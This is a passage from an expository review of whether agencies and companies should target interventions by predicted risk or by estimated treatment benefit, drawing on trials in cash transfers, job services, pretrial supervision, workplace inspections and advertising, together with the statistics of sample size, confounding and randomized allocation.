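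The results from Niger and Kenya also conflict less than they first appear to. The Niger study measured food security over a few months, and the Kenyan trade-off also disappeared when measured by the food-security index. Recipients in Niger spent about two-thirds of their small monthly payments on food. A lump sum of $1,000 is easier to invest, so it may do more for households that already have workers, livestock or a business. The Niger study also didn't estimate who would benefit most, so a rule for finding those people might have done better than any of the three methods.

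Poorer children gained less from Morocco's Tayssir program, at least in mathematics. The program paid families to support their children's schooling. Some families had to prove attendance, while others received money that was only labeled as help with education. The trial assigned whole areas to different versions of the program or to no payments. In *Heterogeneous treatment effect estimation with high-dimensional data in public policy evaluation*, Rehill and Biddle (2024) applied a causal forest to the children's mathematics scores, using 1,936 variables recorded before the payments began.

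Children from poorer families, and those less involved in school at the start, benefited less. Requiring proof of attendance generally lowered the benefit and did more harm to these children. One possible reason is that the poorest families depend on their children's work and lose the payments when they can't meet the condition. Another is school quality. Rehill and Biddle cite research on the same program suggesting that extra demand can lower test scores where schools lack resources.

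This was an exploratory search through very many characteristics, with only 735 households in the comparison group. It also covered only one outcome, maths scores. A poor child whose score didn't improve may still have eaten better, and an agency mainly concerned with hunger would have no reason to give that child lower priority because of a maths test.

### Job services for the unemployed

US states use *profiling* to predict which people claiming unemployment benefits will stay on them longest, then require those people to attend job-search help or training. Kentucky's offices started with the claimants predicted to use the largest share of their benefits. When an office had too few places for everyone with the same score, it drew lots, which created many small randomized trials.

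Black, Smith and colleagues (2003) analyzed these lotteries in *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?* On average, the requirement shortened the time people spent on benefits by about 2.2 weeks and raised their later earnings by over $1,000. But the size of the effect was largely unrelated to how long a claimant was predicted to stay on benefits.

Much of the effect came from people who left benefits early, many of them apparently to avoid the requirement. This makes the weak relationship less surprising. A letter requiring workshop attendance can get people who could soon find work to do so faster, but it does little for people whom no local employer wants to hire, and they are more likely to have high risk scores.

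Each lottery included only claimants at the cut-off score in a particular office and week, so comparing people with different scores also means comparing different places and times. The estimates at each score are imprecise as well. The results are therefore better evidence against a strong relationship between risk and benefit than against a modest one.

An employment office could instead estimate which program would help each person most. In a large Swiss pilot, evaluated by Behncke and colleagues in 2009, a random group of caseworkers received a tool that did this. Liu and colleagues report that the caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations, so the pilot couldn't show whether following them would have helped people find work. Low compliance is also a problem for estimates of policy value, which assume that every decision follows the rule. If caseworkers follow a new rule in only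 one case in ten, most of its estimated advantage disappears.

### Supervision before trial

Courts in much of the United States use risk scores to help decide what happens to defendants before trial. According to Liu and colleagues, over 60 percent of the population lives in jurisdictions that use these tools. The scores predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A judge can then release the defendant with or without conditions, set bail, or order detention.

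A forecast of missed court dates is a better guide to the effect of detention than to the effect of supervised release. Detention physically prevents nearly all missed court dates, so its effect on appearance is close to the defendant's baseline risk, though the forecast doesn't measure the harm of jailing someone who may be innocent. The effect of supervised release depends more on why a defendant might miss court. A check-in call may help someone who forgets dates or has trouble arranging transport, but do nothing for someone determined to flee.

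If most of the highest-risk defendants are determined to flee, they resemble group A in the earlier four-group example, and supervising them would prevent few missed court appearances. Supervision can also harm defendants who would have come to court anyway, since they can get into trouble for missing a check-in.

Court records, such as those from Cook County, Illinois, are a weak basis for estimating these effects, even when analysts separate defendants by risk level and race. The main problem is confounding, because judges may order supervision for the defendants who worry them most, for reasons missing from the data. Supervision would then look less effective than it is. Comparisons between racial groups have a further problem when the outcome is a new arrest, because arrests depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do.

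Pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67 percent after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessment in 2017. Liu and colleagues caution that such successes are hard to separate from the effects of wider reforms. The fall in detention also doesn't show which of the released defendants benefited from supervision.

### Where ranking by risk did well or might

Workplace safety inspections are a better case for ranking by risk. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected from a list of dangerous ones. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries on average over five years, a reduction of 9 percent. Sending inspectors where a model predicted the largest effect would have prevented over twice as many injuries.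 Ranking workplaces by their predicted number of injuries also did well.

This is probably because workplaces differ so much in their number of injuries. Ranking by risk is correct if inspections prevent the same fraction of injuries everywhere, as in the earlier vaccine example. With such large differences in injuries, that fraction would have to vary a great deal to reverse the order. A person's chance of missing court cannot exceed 100 percent, but the number of injuries at a workplace has no such limit, so differences in risk can more easily outweigh differences in the fraction prevented.

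The Los Angeles County homelessness program described earlier might be another good case for targeting by risk, depending on what fraction of homelessness cases the cash prevents. The share of recipients who stay housed doesn't measure that fraction, because even a high-risk group includes people who would have kept their homes without the money. If a randomized trial found that the fraction was small, the county would also need to test the program on people at lower risk, some of whom may be one missed rent payment away from eviction and easier to keep housed.

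## When a noisy benefit estimate loses to an accurate risk score

The two blood pressure trials described earlier included 13,604 patients with usable data, and Yadlowsky and colleagues still couldn't tell from them who gained most from treatment. Risk models often work well with far fewer people. An agency with limited data may therefore have to choose between a poor estimate of benefit, the quantity it needs, and a good estimate of risk.

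### Why benefit takes so much more data than risk

Suppose a trial gives the intervention to half of its n participants, and outcomes have a standard deviation of s. The average effect is the difference between two averages, each taken over n/2 people, so its standard error is:

SE(average effect) = √(s² / (n/2) + s² / (n/2)) = 2s / √n

Now divide the participants into two equal halves, such as younger and older people, and estimate the effect in each. Each estimate uses only n/2 people, so its standard error is 2s / √(n/2). Subtracting one estimate from the other adds their noise together:

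SE(difference in effects) = √2 · 2s / √(n/2) = 4s / √n

This is twice the standard error of the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving one takes four times as many people. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times the sample needed to detect the average effect itself, and detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times.

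For example, suppose an intervention raises the share of people with a good outcome from 50 to 55 percent. The table gives the number of people an analyst needs for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result:

| What the analyst wants to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| An average benefit of 5 points | about 3,100 |
| A benefit of 7.5 points in one half and 2.5 in the other | about 12,500 |
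| A benefit of 6.25 points in one half and 3.75 in the other | about 50,000 |
| A baseline risk of 60% in one half and 40% in the other | about 200 |

The difference in risk is easy to detect because it is large and because the analyst only has to subtract one average from another, rather than one effect from another. Ranking people by benefit is harder than the table shows, because the analyst has to separate many groups and doesn't know in advance which characteristics matter.

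Advertising effects can be smaller still. *The Amenability Framework* cites campaigns that influence perhaps 200 or 300 of every 100,000 people, and notes that an experiment large enough to measure how effects vary may cost more than it is worth. A company that can afford to reach only 1 percent of its customers may not want to spend that budget on an experiment.

### How a biased score can rank people better

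In *Causal Classification*, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2022) analyze when a company or agency would choose people better by predicting outcomes than by estimating effects. They describe a tradeoff between bias (systematic error that more data won't remove) and variance (random error that depends on who happened to be in the sample). An outcome prediction is a biased estimate of benefit, while an effect estimate built from two outcome predictions can avoid that bias but has more variance.

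Suppose an intervention prevents a fifth of bad outcomes. Older applicants have a baseline risk of 40 percent, so it lowers their risk by 8 percentage points. Younger applicants have a baseline risk of 20 percent, so it lowers theirs by 4. Assume that errors are independent and as large as in the earlier T-learner example, typically 5 points for an outcome prediction and 7 for a benefit estimate. The true difference in benefit between the groups is 4 points, but the estimated difference has a standard error of 10, so the benefit estimates rank the groups correctly only 66 percent of the time. The true difference in risk is 20 points and the estimated difference has a standard error of 7, so the risk scores rank them correctly more than 99 percent of the time.

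Taken as an estimate of benefit, the risk score is absurd. It gives 40 points for older applicants and 20 for younger ones, when the truth is 8 and 4. But it overstates the benefit by 32 points for the older group and by 16 for the younger, so the bias pushes the scores apart in the right direction. In general, write a score as the true benefit plus bias B(x) plus noise. For two people a and b, where a gains more, the expected gap between their scores is:

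[τ(a) − τ(b)] + [B(a) − B(b)]

If the bias grows with benefit, it widens the gap, and random errors are less likely to reverse the order.

The same precision does harm when people at higher risk benefit less. If younger applicants gained 8 points and older ones 4, the benefit estimates would still be right 66 percent of the time, but the risk scores would almost always be wrong. More data would help only the benefit estimates. With sixteen times as much, their errors would typically fall to a quarter of their size, and they would be right about 95 percent of the time.

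Fernández-Loría and Provost identify three conditions that favor predicting outcomes. First, outcomes and effects are correlated, as in the original version of this example. Second, a different cut-off can correct part of the bias. For instance, a score that overstates everyone's benefit may still select roughly the right people if the agency raises the cut-off. Third, data on one of the two potential outcomes are scarce, which is common when few people have had the intervention. They conclude that some organizations might make good decisions without any data on how people respond to the intervention.

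*The Amenability Framework* gives a condition for when the biased score is better. Suppose the benefit estimate and the score both contain noise with a standard deviation of 1. True benefit varies across people with a standard deviation of 1/λ, and the quantity behind the score varies with a standard deviation of λ. If ρ is the correlation between these two quantities, then:

- Correlation of the benefit estimate with true benefit: 1 / √(1 + λ²)
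- Correlation of the score with true benefit: ρλ / √(1 + λ²)

The risk score is the better guide when λρ is greater than 1. If λ is 2, for example, ρ has to be above 0.5. This extends the earlier comparison of r with ρ by including noise in both rankings.

In the four-group example, the benefit estimate tracks true benefit more closely than the risk score does, even though its errors are larger (7 points, compared with 5 for predicted risk). With errors of this size, the risk score would need a correlation with benefit above 0.47 to be the better guide, but the actual correlation is 0.21.

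### A test with nearly 14 million advertising records

*The Amenability Framework* also includes a test on data from the advertising platform Criteo, which had randomly shown ads to 85 percent of nearly 14 million users. Only about 0.3 percent of users bought something, and the ads raised that share by about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers trained one model to estimate the effect of the ads on purchases and another to predict purchases without the ads. They used 10 million records for training and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

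The model that predicted purchases ranked users by effect better than the model trained to estimate effects. In each model's top-ranked tenth of users, the effect was roughly seven times the average. Both the true effect and the bias rose with a user's predicted chance of buying, which helps a biased score rank users by effect.

*Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) cites a similar result from online advertising. With unlimited data, an accurate effect model should make better decisions, but in this case models optimized for estimating effects made worse decisions than models optimized for assigning treatment, even with over half a billion training records.

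These results support using forecasts, but not starting with the people who have the worst outlook. In the Criteo test, a high score marked a likely buyer, so ranking users by their risk of *not* buying would have reversed the successful ranking and put the people least likely to buy first.

An agency without a trial can roughly check whether to help the highest-risk or lowest-risk people first. If, as assumed earlier, the intervention shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount, the agency needs only its forecasts and a guess at the largest benefit anyone would get. If that benefit is 10 percentage points, it goes to people with a (1 − 0.10) / 2 = 45 percent chance of a good outcome without help. If everyone's chance is below 45 percent, the agency should start with the people most likely to do well. If everyone's chance is above 45 percent, it should start with those at highest risk.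 If people fall on both sides, neither order is fully reliable, though one may still find the right group if the budget is large enough.

The equal-shift assumption can easily fail. *The Amenability Framework* suggests that retention offers often appeal most to customers already inclined to stay, which would help explain why ranking by churn risk did poorly in Ascarza's experiments.

### Five trials closer to the size agencies have

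Few agencies have data on millions of people. Sharma and Wilder compared the two rankings in five randomized trials with between 236 and 3,712 usable participants. They trained a risk model on participants who had not received the intervention. For the benefit model, they calculated doubly robust scores and trained a random forest to predict them from people's characteristics. They then used participants they had set aside to compare both rankings with a lottery.

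The third column below applies the earlier formula to each trial. It gives, in standard deviations of the outcome, the smallest difference in benefit between two halves of the participants that researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting.

| Trial | People | Smallest detectable difference | Benefit-based compared with risk-based targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licorice solution for sore throats | 236 | 0.73 | No clear difference |
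| Acupuncture for headaches | 401 | 0.56 | No clear difference |
| Job training | 722 | 0.42 | Apparently better, but intervals overlap |
| Capital grants to very poor families | 796 | 0.40 | No clear difference |
| Smaller kindergarten classes | 3,712 | 0.18 | Significantly better |

For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs about half the time, 0.4 standard deviations is 20 percentage points, so four of these trials could detect only very large differences in benefit. The benefit models had even less data to learn from, because part of each trial was reserved for testing.

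Benefit-based targeting clearly won only in the largest trial, as expected from the arithmetic. But the trials differ in many other ways, so size may not be the only reason. Sharma and Wilder also consider that the recorded characteristics may predict too poorly who benefits, in which case recruiting more people wouldn't help much. The acupuncture data, for instance, included age, sex, years of headaches and whether the patient had migraines.

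Risk-based targeting didn't clearly win in any of the five trials either. It tended to do better than a lottery, as the earlier curves of benefit against risk suggested, but the confidence intervals always overlapped.

### Why benefit-based targeting always won in the simulation

Sharma and Wilder also tested how well benefit-based targeting would do if an agency could estimate benefit accurately. In this part of the study, which they call semi-synthetic, they ranked people by doubly robust scores that include each person's recorded outcome, instead of by predicted benefit. Benefit-based targeting then did significantly better than risk-based targeting in all five trials.

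The appendix to Sharma and Wilder's study confirms that they used the observed outcomes both to build the ranking and to measure its success. This is an extreme form of the earlier problem of scoring a rule on the data used to build it. Without added confounding, benefit-based targeting can't do worse than risk-based targeting, because the top fifth of a list of numbers always has at least as high an average as any other fifth.

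The earlier table of scores for group B shows how large the inflation can be. Everyone in that group has the same recorded characteristics and an expected benefit of 10 points, so no rule based on those characteristics can do better than a lottery. But a quarter of the people in the trial went without the intervention and had a bad outcome, which gives them the highest score, 1.10. An analyst who used these scores to fill places for a quarter of the group would choose these people and report an average gain of 110 points.

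Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that no agency could rank people this way, because it would need to know their outcomes in advance. They meant the exercise to mimic a very accurate model. But even a perfect model of τ(x) predicts only the average benefit among people with the same characteristics, whereas these scores also reflect chance variation in each person's outcomes. The simulated gains are therefore a poor guide to what better estimates of benefit would achieve.

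### Simulated confounding

Most agencies would have to estimate benefit from ordinary records, so Sharma and Wilder tested how biased data affect the rankings. They removed between 5 and 40 percent of the people from each trial's training data, choosing treated people with the highest scores and untreated people with the lowest.

The advantage of targeting by predicted benefit shrank in the class-size trial as the researchers removed more data, until the two rankings were about even. In the sore-throat, acupuncture and grant trials, the results barely changed. This doesn't show that confounding is harmless, because confounding can't make a ranking much worse if it contains little information to begin with. In the semi-synthetic version, benefit-based targeting did at least as well as risk-based targeting at every level of confounding when everyone's outcome counted equally. That comparison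 has the same flaw as before, because each person's recorded outcome affected both the ranking and its measured success.

The severity of the simulated confounding is also unclear. An untreated person gets a low score by doing better than the model expected, so the procedure described above removes people with good outcomes from both the treated and the untreated. In group B, removing 20 percent of the treated and 20 percent of the untreated in this way would lower the share of good outcomes from 60 to 50 percent among treated people and from 50 to 37.5 percent among untreated people. The estimated benefit would be 12.5 points, close to the true 10. But in their written explanation, Sharma and Wilder say they removed untreated people who did badly. That would raise the share of good outcomes among untreated people to 62.5 percent and turn the estimated benefit into a loss of 12.5 points.

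Confounding can badly distort benefit estimates without changing how people are ranked. If it adds the same amount to everyone's estimated benefit, the order stays the same, and if it adds more for people who benefit more, it can even improve the ranking. It can make the ranking worse when the bias gets smaller as true benefit increases. For example, when caseworkers give places to the most fragile applicants, the intervention looks less effective than it is. This harms the ranking if caseworkers do it most often among the kinds of people the intervention helps most.

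### How much extra weight would favor ranking by risk

An agency may care more about improving the lives of people at high risk. Sharma and Wilder represented this with welfare weights, which set how much a unit of improvement counts for one person compared with another:

weight ∝ e^(α·p)

Here p is a person's position in the risk ranking, from 0 for the lowest risk to 1 for the highest. A person at the 75th percentile of risk counts e^(α/2) times as much as a person at the 25th. The researchers looked for the smallest α at which risk-based targeting did better, up to the α that makes this ratio 100.

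The next table gives their results as ratios. A ratio of 1 means risk-based targeting did at least as well even with equal weights, and "none" means no ratio below 100 was enough.

| Trial | Predicted benefit, 10% removed | Predicted benefit, 40% removed | Own scores, 10% removed | Own scores, 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital grants | 1 | 1 | 70 | 1 |
| Job training | none | none | 26 | 1.6 |
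| Sore throats | 1 | 1 | 55 | 7.4 |
| Acupuncture | 4.5 | 5.8 | 43 | 18 |
| Class size | 4.5 | 2.1 | none | none |

Sharma and Wilder conclude that where benefit-based targeting works at all, only relatively extreme weights would justify ranking by risk. Their evidence comes mostly from the two columns based on people's own scores, which exaggerate the gains from benefit-based targeting. In the class-size trial, the only real dataset where benefit-based targeting clearly did better, a weight ratio of 2.7 was enough to justify ranking by risk once they removed 20 percent of the data. A school district could reasonably choose that ratio.

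The figures for predicted benefit also vary erratically. For acupuncture, the required ratio is 4.5 with 10 percent of the data removed, above the limit with 15 percent removed, and 90 with 20 percent removed. For job training, it is 1 at two levels of confounding and above the limit at the other six. This variation probably reflects the small samples, so no single entry is very reliable.

The researchers also tried Nash welfare, which multiplies people's outcomes together and so gives more credit for improving a low outcome than a high one. In the semi-synthetic version, ranking by risk did better on this measure only in the grant trial, at high levels of confounding.

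Sharma and Wilder became more cautious between versions of the paper. In the abstract of their first preprint, from November 2024, they called targeting by risk almost always inferior to targeting by estimated benefit, even when the estimates are biased. In the version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they limit this claim to cases where accurate estimation is possible, and add that most of the five trials lacked the data for it. They still suggest that large administrative datasets may be worth using despite some confounding. That idea is reasonable to test, but its support comes largely from the semi-synthetic results.

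### Reducing noise with short-term signals

One way an agency can reduce the noise in its benefit estimates is to change the outcome that the model learns from. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy quotes the researcher Dean Eckles on a clinical trial that measures deaths from any cause after five years. Patients may die of many things, so much of the variation in that outcome could be unrelated to the treatment.

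Suppose a customer's monthly spending varies unpredictably and independently from month to month, with a standard deviation of $20. An offer raises spending by $5 a month for three months and then has no further effect. Over three months, the total effect is $15 and the noise is 20 × √3, or about $35. Over three years, the effect is still $15, but the noise is 20 × √36, or $120. Measuring the effect as precisely over three years as over three months would take twelve times as many customers.

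*Doing More with Less* (Huang and Ascarza, 2024) shows that this problem can keep targeting from improving long-term results when a company trains its benefit model on the long-term outcome it cares about. If that outcome adds up repeated actions such as purchases, unexplained differences between customers accumulate over time. The paper proposes estimating each customer's benefit in terms of a *surrogate index*, a prediction of the long-term outcome from short-term behavior, which leaves out much of the later noise.

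Huang and Ascarza build the index from two models, one of when a customer made their last observed purchase and one of how intensively they were buying. A customer who has bought nothing recently may have left for good or may just buy rarely, and modeling timing and intensity separately reduces the noise this ambiguity adds. In simulations and a real application, short-term signals produced significantly better long-run targeting than the long-term outcome itself, and separate models worked better than existing ways of building the index.

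Field experiments with Boston Globe Media's subscribers support the same approach. *Targeting for Long-Term Outcomes* (2020) compared a targeting rule trained on predicted long-term outcomes with one trained on the true outcomes. The researchers found no detectable difference in performance and could rule out large losses from using the predictions. The rule trained on predictions also did better than one trained directly on short-term proxies. According to the published version, the approach earned the company an estimated $4 million to $5 million more over three years than its existing policy. The researchers caution that the lack of a detectable difference may partly reflect statistical uncertainty, and that other subscription businesses might not see such good results.

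Using a more frequent outcome can also reduce noise. In the Criteo data, 4.7 percent of users visited the advertiser's website, and the ads raised this by about 1 percentage point. Relative to each outcome's spread, the average effect on visits was about 2.6 times the average effect on purchases, so detecting it would take about a seventh as many people. A model trained to predict the effect on visits ranked users by the effect on purchases about as well as a model trained on purchases did.

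Short-term signals can also mislead. If an offer persuades customers to buy in March what they would have bought in June, a model trained on spring sales will favor people who gain the company nothing over the year. An ad may also bring people to a website who can't afford to buy anything there. *The Amenability Framework* recommends asking whether the same traits drive the short-term and long-term effects, and in the same direction, which an agency can't determine from short-term data alone.

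Other remedies use more structure or more observations per person. Hybrid rules need to estimate only a few numbers from a trial, which made them competitive with a causal forest for student-aid reminders. Repeated experiments on the same customers can also help by revealing lasting differences between them. In the 140 marketing campaigns described earlier, Ebbes and colleagues attribute about 80 percent of the targeting gains to these differences.

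## Collecting data that reveals benefit

An agency that has always served its highest-risk applicants can't learn from its own records whom it helps. Suppose the agency in the earlier four-group example has given its 100 places to group A every year. In its records, 76 percent of group A had a bad outcome with the intervention, and 50, 30 and 10 percent of groups B, C and D had one without it. Those figures would be the same whether the intervention lowered group A's risk by 4 points or by 20, and whether it would do nothing for group B or halve that group's risk. The overlap condition fails for everyone, because e(x) is 1 above the cut-off and 0 below it. Another decade of the same policy would still produce no records of group A without the intervention or of the other groups with it.

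Records from before the program would provide data on untreated people in group A, though other changes over the same years could distort the comparison, as at Kaiser Permanente. The data would still include nobody from groups B, C or D who got help.

Even when a strict rule leaves no overlap, an analyst can try to improve it by considering every effect consistent with the data. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) does this for a pretrial risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin, looking for a new rule that won't lead to worse outcomes than the old one. If the analyst treated new violent crimes as only mildly harmful, the method could safely classify some defendants as lower risk. If the analyst treated them as very harmful, it kept the existing score. To learn more, an agency usually has to let something other than risk affect who gets help.

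### A lottery when places are short

The simplest solution is to draw lots among eligible people, as Oregon did for Medicaid. A lottery fills the same number of places as any other rule, and the losers are comparable to the winners. But it shows the benefit only for people who enter it, who in Camden were patients with very high hospital use.

Johnson County, Kansas, avoided this problem by randomizing at several levels of risk. In *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach*, Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues (2025) describe a model that predicted who would return to jail within a year. The county's crisis team could contact 100 extra people a month. The researchers randomly assigned about 8,000 residents with a recent jail booking and a history of mental health needs to an outreach group or a control group. Each month the team received 40 names from the very top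 of the risk ranking, 40 from the middle fifth and 20 from the bottom two-fifths, without knowing which risk level each name came from. The researchers picked matching names from the control group in the same way.

The trial included people at moderate risk because outreach might do too little for those with the greatest needs. But outreach worked best in the highest-risk group, more than half of whom returned to jail within a year. It affected their use of mental health services, ambulance calls and involvement with the criminal justice system. The trial therefore supports ranking by risk for this program, but it is unclear how strongly. The paper reports 3,221 participants in the text and 1,523 in a table, and either number is small for comparing effects between groups.

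### Mixing priority with chance

Many agencies won't accept a lottery that gives a person in crisis the same chance as anyone else. Wilder and Welle (2024), in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*, propose giving everyone some chance of a place, with a higher chance for people at higher risk.

The agency first chooses a function u(x) for how much it values serving a person with characteristics x. This could be the person's predicted risk. It then needs to choose p(x), each person's chance of a place. If τ is the average effect across everyone, the best achievable precision for estimating it depends on:

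V = E[Var(Y(1) | X) / p(X) + Var(Y(0) | X) / (1 − p(X)) + (τ(X) − τ)²]

A larger V means a noisier estimate. The agency doesn't know how much outcomes vary before the trial, so the default design assumes only that the variation has an upper limit. Preparing for the worst case then amounts to treating outcomes as equally variable for everyone, and the problem becomes:

minimize E[1 / p(X) + 1 / (1 − p(X))]

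subject to E[p(X) u(X)] ≥ c and E[p(X)] ≤ b

The first constraint guarantees a minimum level of service to high-risk people, and the second keeps the agency within its budget b. A computer solves the problem on a sample of past applicants and finds a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint. When a new applicant arrives, the agency uses their score and the two multipliers to calculate their chance of a place, then draws at random, so it can handle applicants one at a time. Repeating the calculation for different values of c gives a curve that shows the trade-off between serving high-risk people now and learning the average effect.

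The trade-off is favorable at first because the sum 1/p + 1/(1 − p) rises slowly as p moves away from 50 percent and steeply as p nears 0 or 100 percent. The sum is 4 when p is 50 percent, 6.25 at 80 percent, 11 at 90 percent and 101 at 99 percent. The table applies this to the four-group example with 200 places, using chances chosen for simplicity. An optimized design would do slightly better.

| Chance of a place for A, B, C, D | Share of people heading for a bad outcome who get a place | People needed for the same precision, relative to a lottery |
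|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% | 64% | 1.3 |
| 90%, 80%, 20%, 10% | 70% | 2.2 |
| 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 76% | No number is enough |

Wilder and Welle also prove how many past applicants an agency needs to compute a nearly optimal design. The error is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of applicants, and depends on the number of constraints but not on how many characteristics the agency records. The calculation doesn't use outcomes. The number of people needed to detect an effect is a separate question.

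They tested the designs on records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. One dataset covered 9,213 people who had been eligible for housing assistance, with frequent emergency room visits as the outcome. The other covered 76,052 people released from jail, with return to jail as the outcome. The people and their predicted risks were real, but the researchers simulated the effects by assuming that help would remove a tenth of everyone's risk. Designs that achieved 90 percent of the best possible result in reaching high-risk people needed about 1.5 to 3 times as many participants as a plain lottery. The results hardly changed when the researchers simulated equal effects for everyone, or effects that peaked at moderate risk. Requiring the program to serve Black and White people about equally well reduced precision only slightly.

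These figures are for estimating one average effect, so an agency that wants to target by benefit would need more people. The designs produce the most evidence about people near the budget cut-off, and evidence about people at either extreme accumulates up to 1.5 times more slowly than average. Still, their records are much better than those of a strict ranking, because every person's chance of a place is known and lies between 0 and 1. An analyst can therefore compute doubly robust scores without worrying about hidden confounding.

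Many agencies keep waiting lists, which complicates a one-time draw. In *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization*, Lee, Sundberg and colleagues (2026) randomize which priority queue a person joins, giving people at higher risk better odds of the top queue. Under existing rules, higher queues then go first and people within a queue wait their turn. Whether someone gets a place still depends partly on when they applied, and more people in desperate circumstances may apply during a recession. To account for this, the researchers use the random queue as an instrument, much as analysts used Oregon's lottery. This works only if the queue affects people solely through whether they eventually get a place, so it fails if waiting itself harms people. Their tests used records of 2,317 people from a county housing program, again with simulated effects.

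An older compromise, the *tie-breaker design*, serves everyone above one risk threshold and nobody below a lower one, and uses a lottery for those in between. According to *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022), a university has used one to offer remedial English to new students. The design is easy to explain and always serves the people at highest risk. But in the four-group example, it would randomize only groups B and C, so the agency would learn that they gain 10 and 9 points but not that group A gains only 4.

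### Comparing people on either side of a cut-off

An agency that refuses to randomize can still compare people just above its risk threshold with people just below it, as Perdomo and colleagues did for Wisconsin's dropout warnings. The result applies only near the threshold. It is good evidence of whether adding a few places would be worthwhile, since the people just below the threshold are next in line, but poor evidence of whether the ranking is in the right order. If benefit peaks near the threshold, the comparison will also make the program as a whole look better than it is.

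The threshold method also wastes most of the data. In Wilder and Welle's simulations, it needed 4 to 10 times as many people as a plain lottery, and often over 3 times as many as the design that kept 90 percent of the benefit of targeting. These figures favor the threshold method because they leave out the bias it can introduce by fitting straight lines on each side of the threshold.

Shortages sometimes create a comparison group by accident. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a planned trial of rental assistance, as well as a way to study the assistance without a trial. Researchers could compare people who happen to call the helpline on a day when the money has run out with people who call when it hasn't. Lee and colleagues' concern about timing applies here too. If funds tend to run out when rents jump or a local employer closes, people who call on those days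 may be worse off in ways the records don't capture.

### Limiting the harm from hidden confounding

Agencies often have old records of decisions that staff made at their own discretion, so similar people were sometimes helped and sometimes not. This gives the records overlap, but hidden confounding may still bias estimates made from them. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) study how to choose a rule that won't do harm as long as the confounding stays within a stated limit.

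Let e be the recorded share of similar people who got the intervention, and let e* be a person's true chance of getting it, which may also depend on how they would fare. The analyst picks a number Γ, at least 1, and assumes that:

1/Γ ≤ [e* / (1 − e*)] / [e / (1 − e)] ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Γ is 2 and half of similar people got help, any one person's true chance of getting help could be anywhere from 33 to 67 percent. Inverse-probability weighting would normally give each person in this group who got help a weight of 2, but the correct weight could be anywhere from 1.5 to 3.

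For each candidate rule, the method finds the weights within these limits that make the rule look worst compared with current practice. It then picks the rule with the best worst case. Current practice is also a candidate, and its difference from itself is always zero, so even in its worst case the chosen rule does no worse than current practice in the sample. Kallus and Zhou prove that this also holds in reality, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as data accumulate. The guarantee holds only if Γ is large enough to cover the actual confounding.

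Hormone therapy for menopause provided a realistic test. An observational study in the Women's Health Initiative suggested that the therapy cut coronary heart disease by 40 to 50 percent. The hormone arm of a parallel randomized trial ended early because heart disease had risen dangerously. Kallus and Zhou trained rules on 48,458 women from the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women from the trial. The outcome was blood pressure plus an invented bonus for treatment to represent symptom relief.

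With a moderate bonus, standard methods did more harm than treating nobody, while the cautious method did some good at moderate values of Γ. With a small bonus, the cautious method correctly treated almost nobody. With a large bonus, it treated too few women and did worse than the standard methods, because caution withholds treatment from people who would benefit when an intervention helps nearly everyone.

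An agency can't determine the right Γ from its data alone, but it can choose a value by asking whether staff might have relied on an unrecorded factor as influential as, say, age or sex. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) analyzes another cautious standard, which minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best rule rather than from current practice. Kallus and Zhou's guarantee also requires overlap, so it doesn't apply to an agency that has always followed its risk score strictly.

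### Choosing groups takes fewer people than measuring every effect

An agency can choose the right groups without knowing every group's benefit precisely. In the earlier example, the true benefits are 4 points for group A and 10 points for group B. A trial needs about 7,300 people from the two groups for an 80 percent chance of showing a statistically significant difference in benefit, but only about 1,500 for a 90 percent chance that the agency picks group B.

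Casacuberta and Hardt (2026), in *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates*, prove that choosing which groups to treat can require less data than estimating every group's effect. Suppose an agency divides the population into M groups, such as schools or age bands, can treat K of them, and wants to achieve at least a share 1 − ε of the best possible total benefit. Estimating every group's effect to within ε requires a sample size proportional to M/ε². For many patterns of effects, choosing groups that meet the agency's goal requires a sample size proportional to only M/ε, apart from a logarithmic factor.

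Suppose effects run from 0 to 1 and every estimate is off by at most ρ. Only groups whose true effect is within 2ρ of the cut-off can end up on the wrong side, and each swap between two such groups loses at most 4ρ of benefit. If effects are spread fairly evenly, the share of groups that close to the cut-off is also proportional to ρ, so the total loss is proportional to ρ². An agency that can accept a loss of 1 percent therefore needs estimates accurate to roughly 0.1 instead of 0.01.

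The proof assumes that every group costs the same to treat, that treatment harms no group, and that the agency can estimate each group's effect without bias. It also assumes that effects are spread smoothly, so that no short interval contains far more than its share of groups. Clustering does no harm if the groups' effects are almost equal, because swapping them then loses almost no benefit. It is a problem when many groups lie slightly above the cut-off and many others slightly below it. An agency can often avoid this by changing the budget a little, so that the cut-off falls where there are fewer groups.

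The scale of the benefits may be the most restrictive condition in practice. If benefits range from 0 to 10 percentage points instead of 0 to 100, the estimates have to be ten times as precise to keep the same share of the total benefit, which takes a hundred times as many people. Casacuberta and Hardt suggest a sample of M/ε people as a rule of thumb, where M is the number of groups and ε is the share of the benefit that may be lost. For 78 schools and a loss of 10 percent, that is 780 students, or ten per school. With five treated and five untreated students, a school's estimated effect would have a standard error of about 0.6 standard deviations, which would hardly help if the true effects differed by 0.2.

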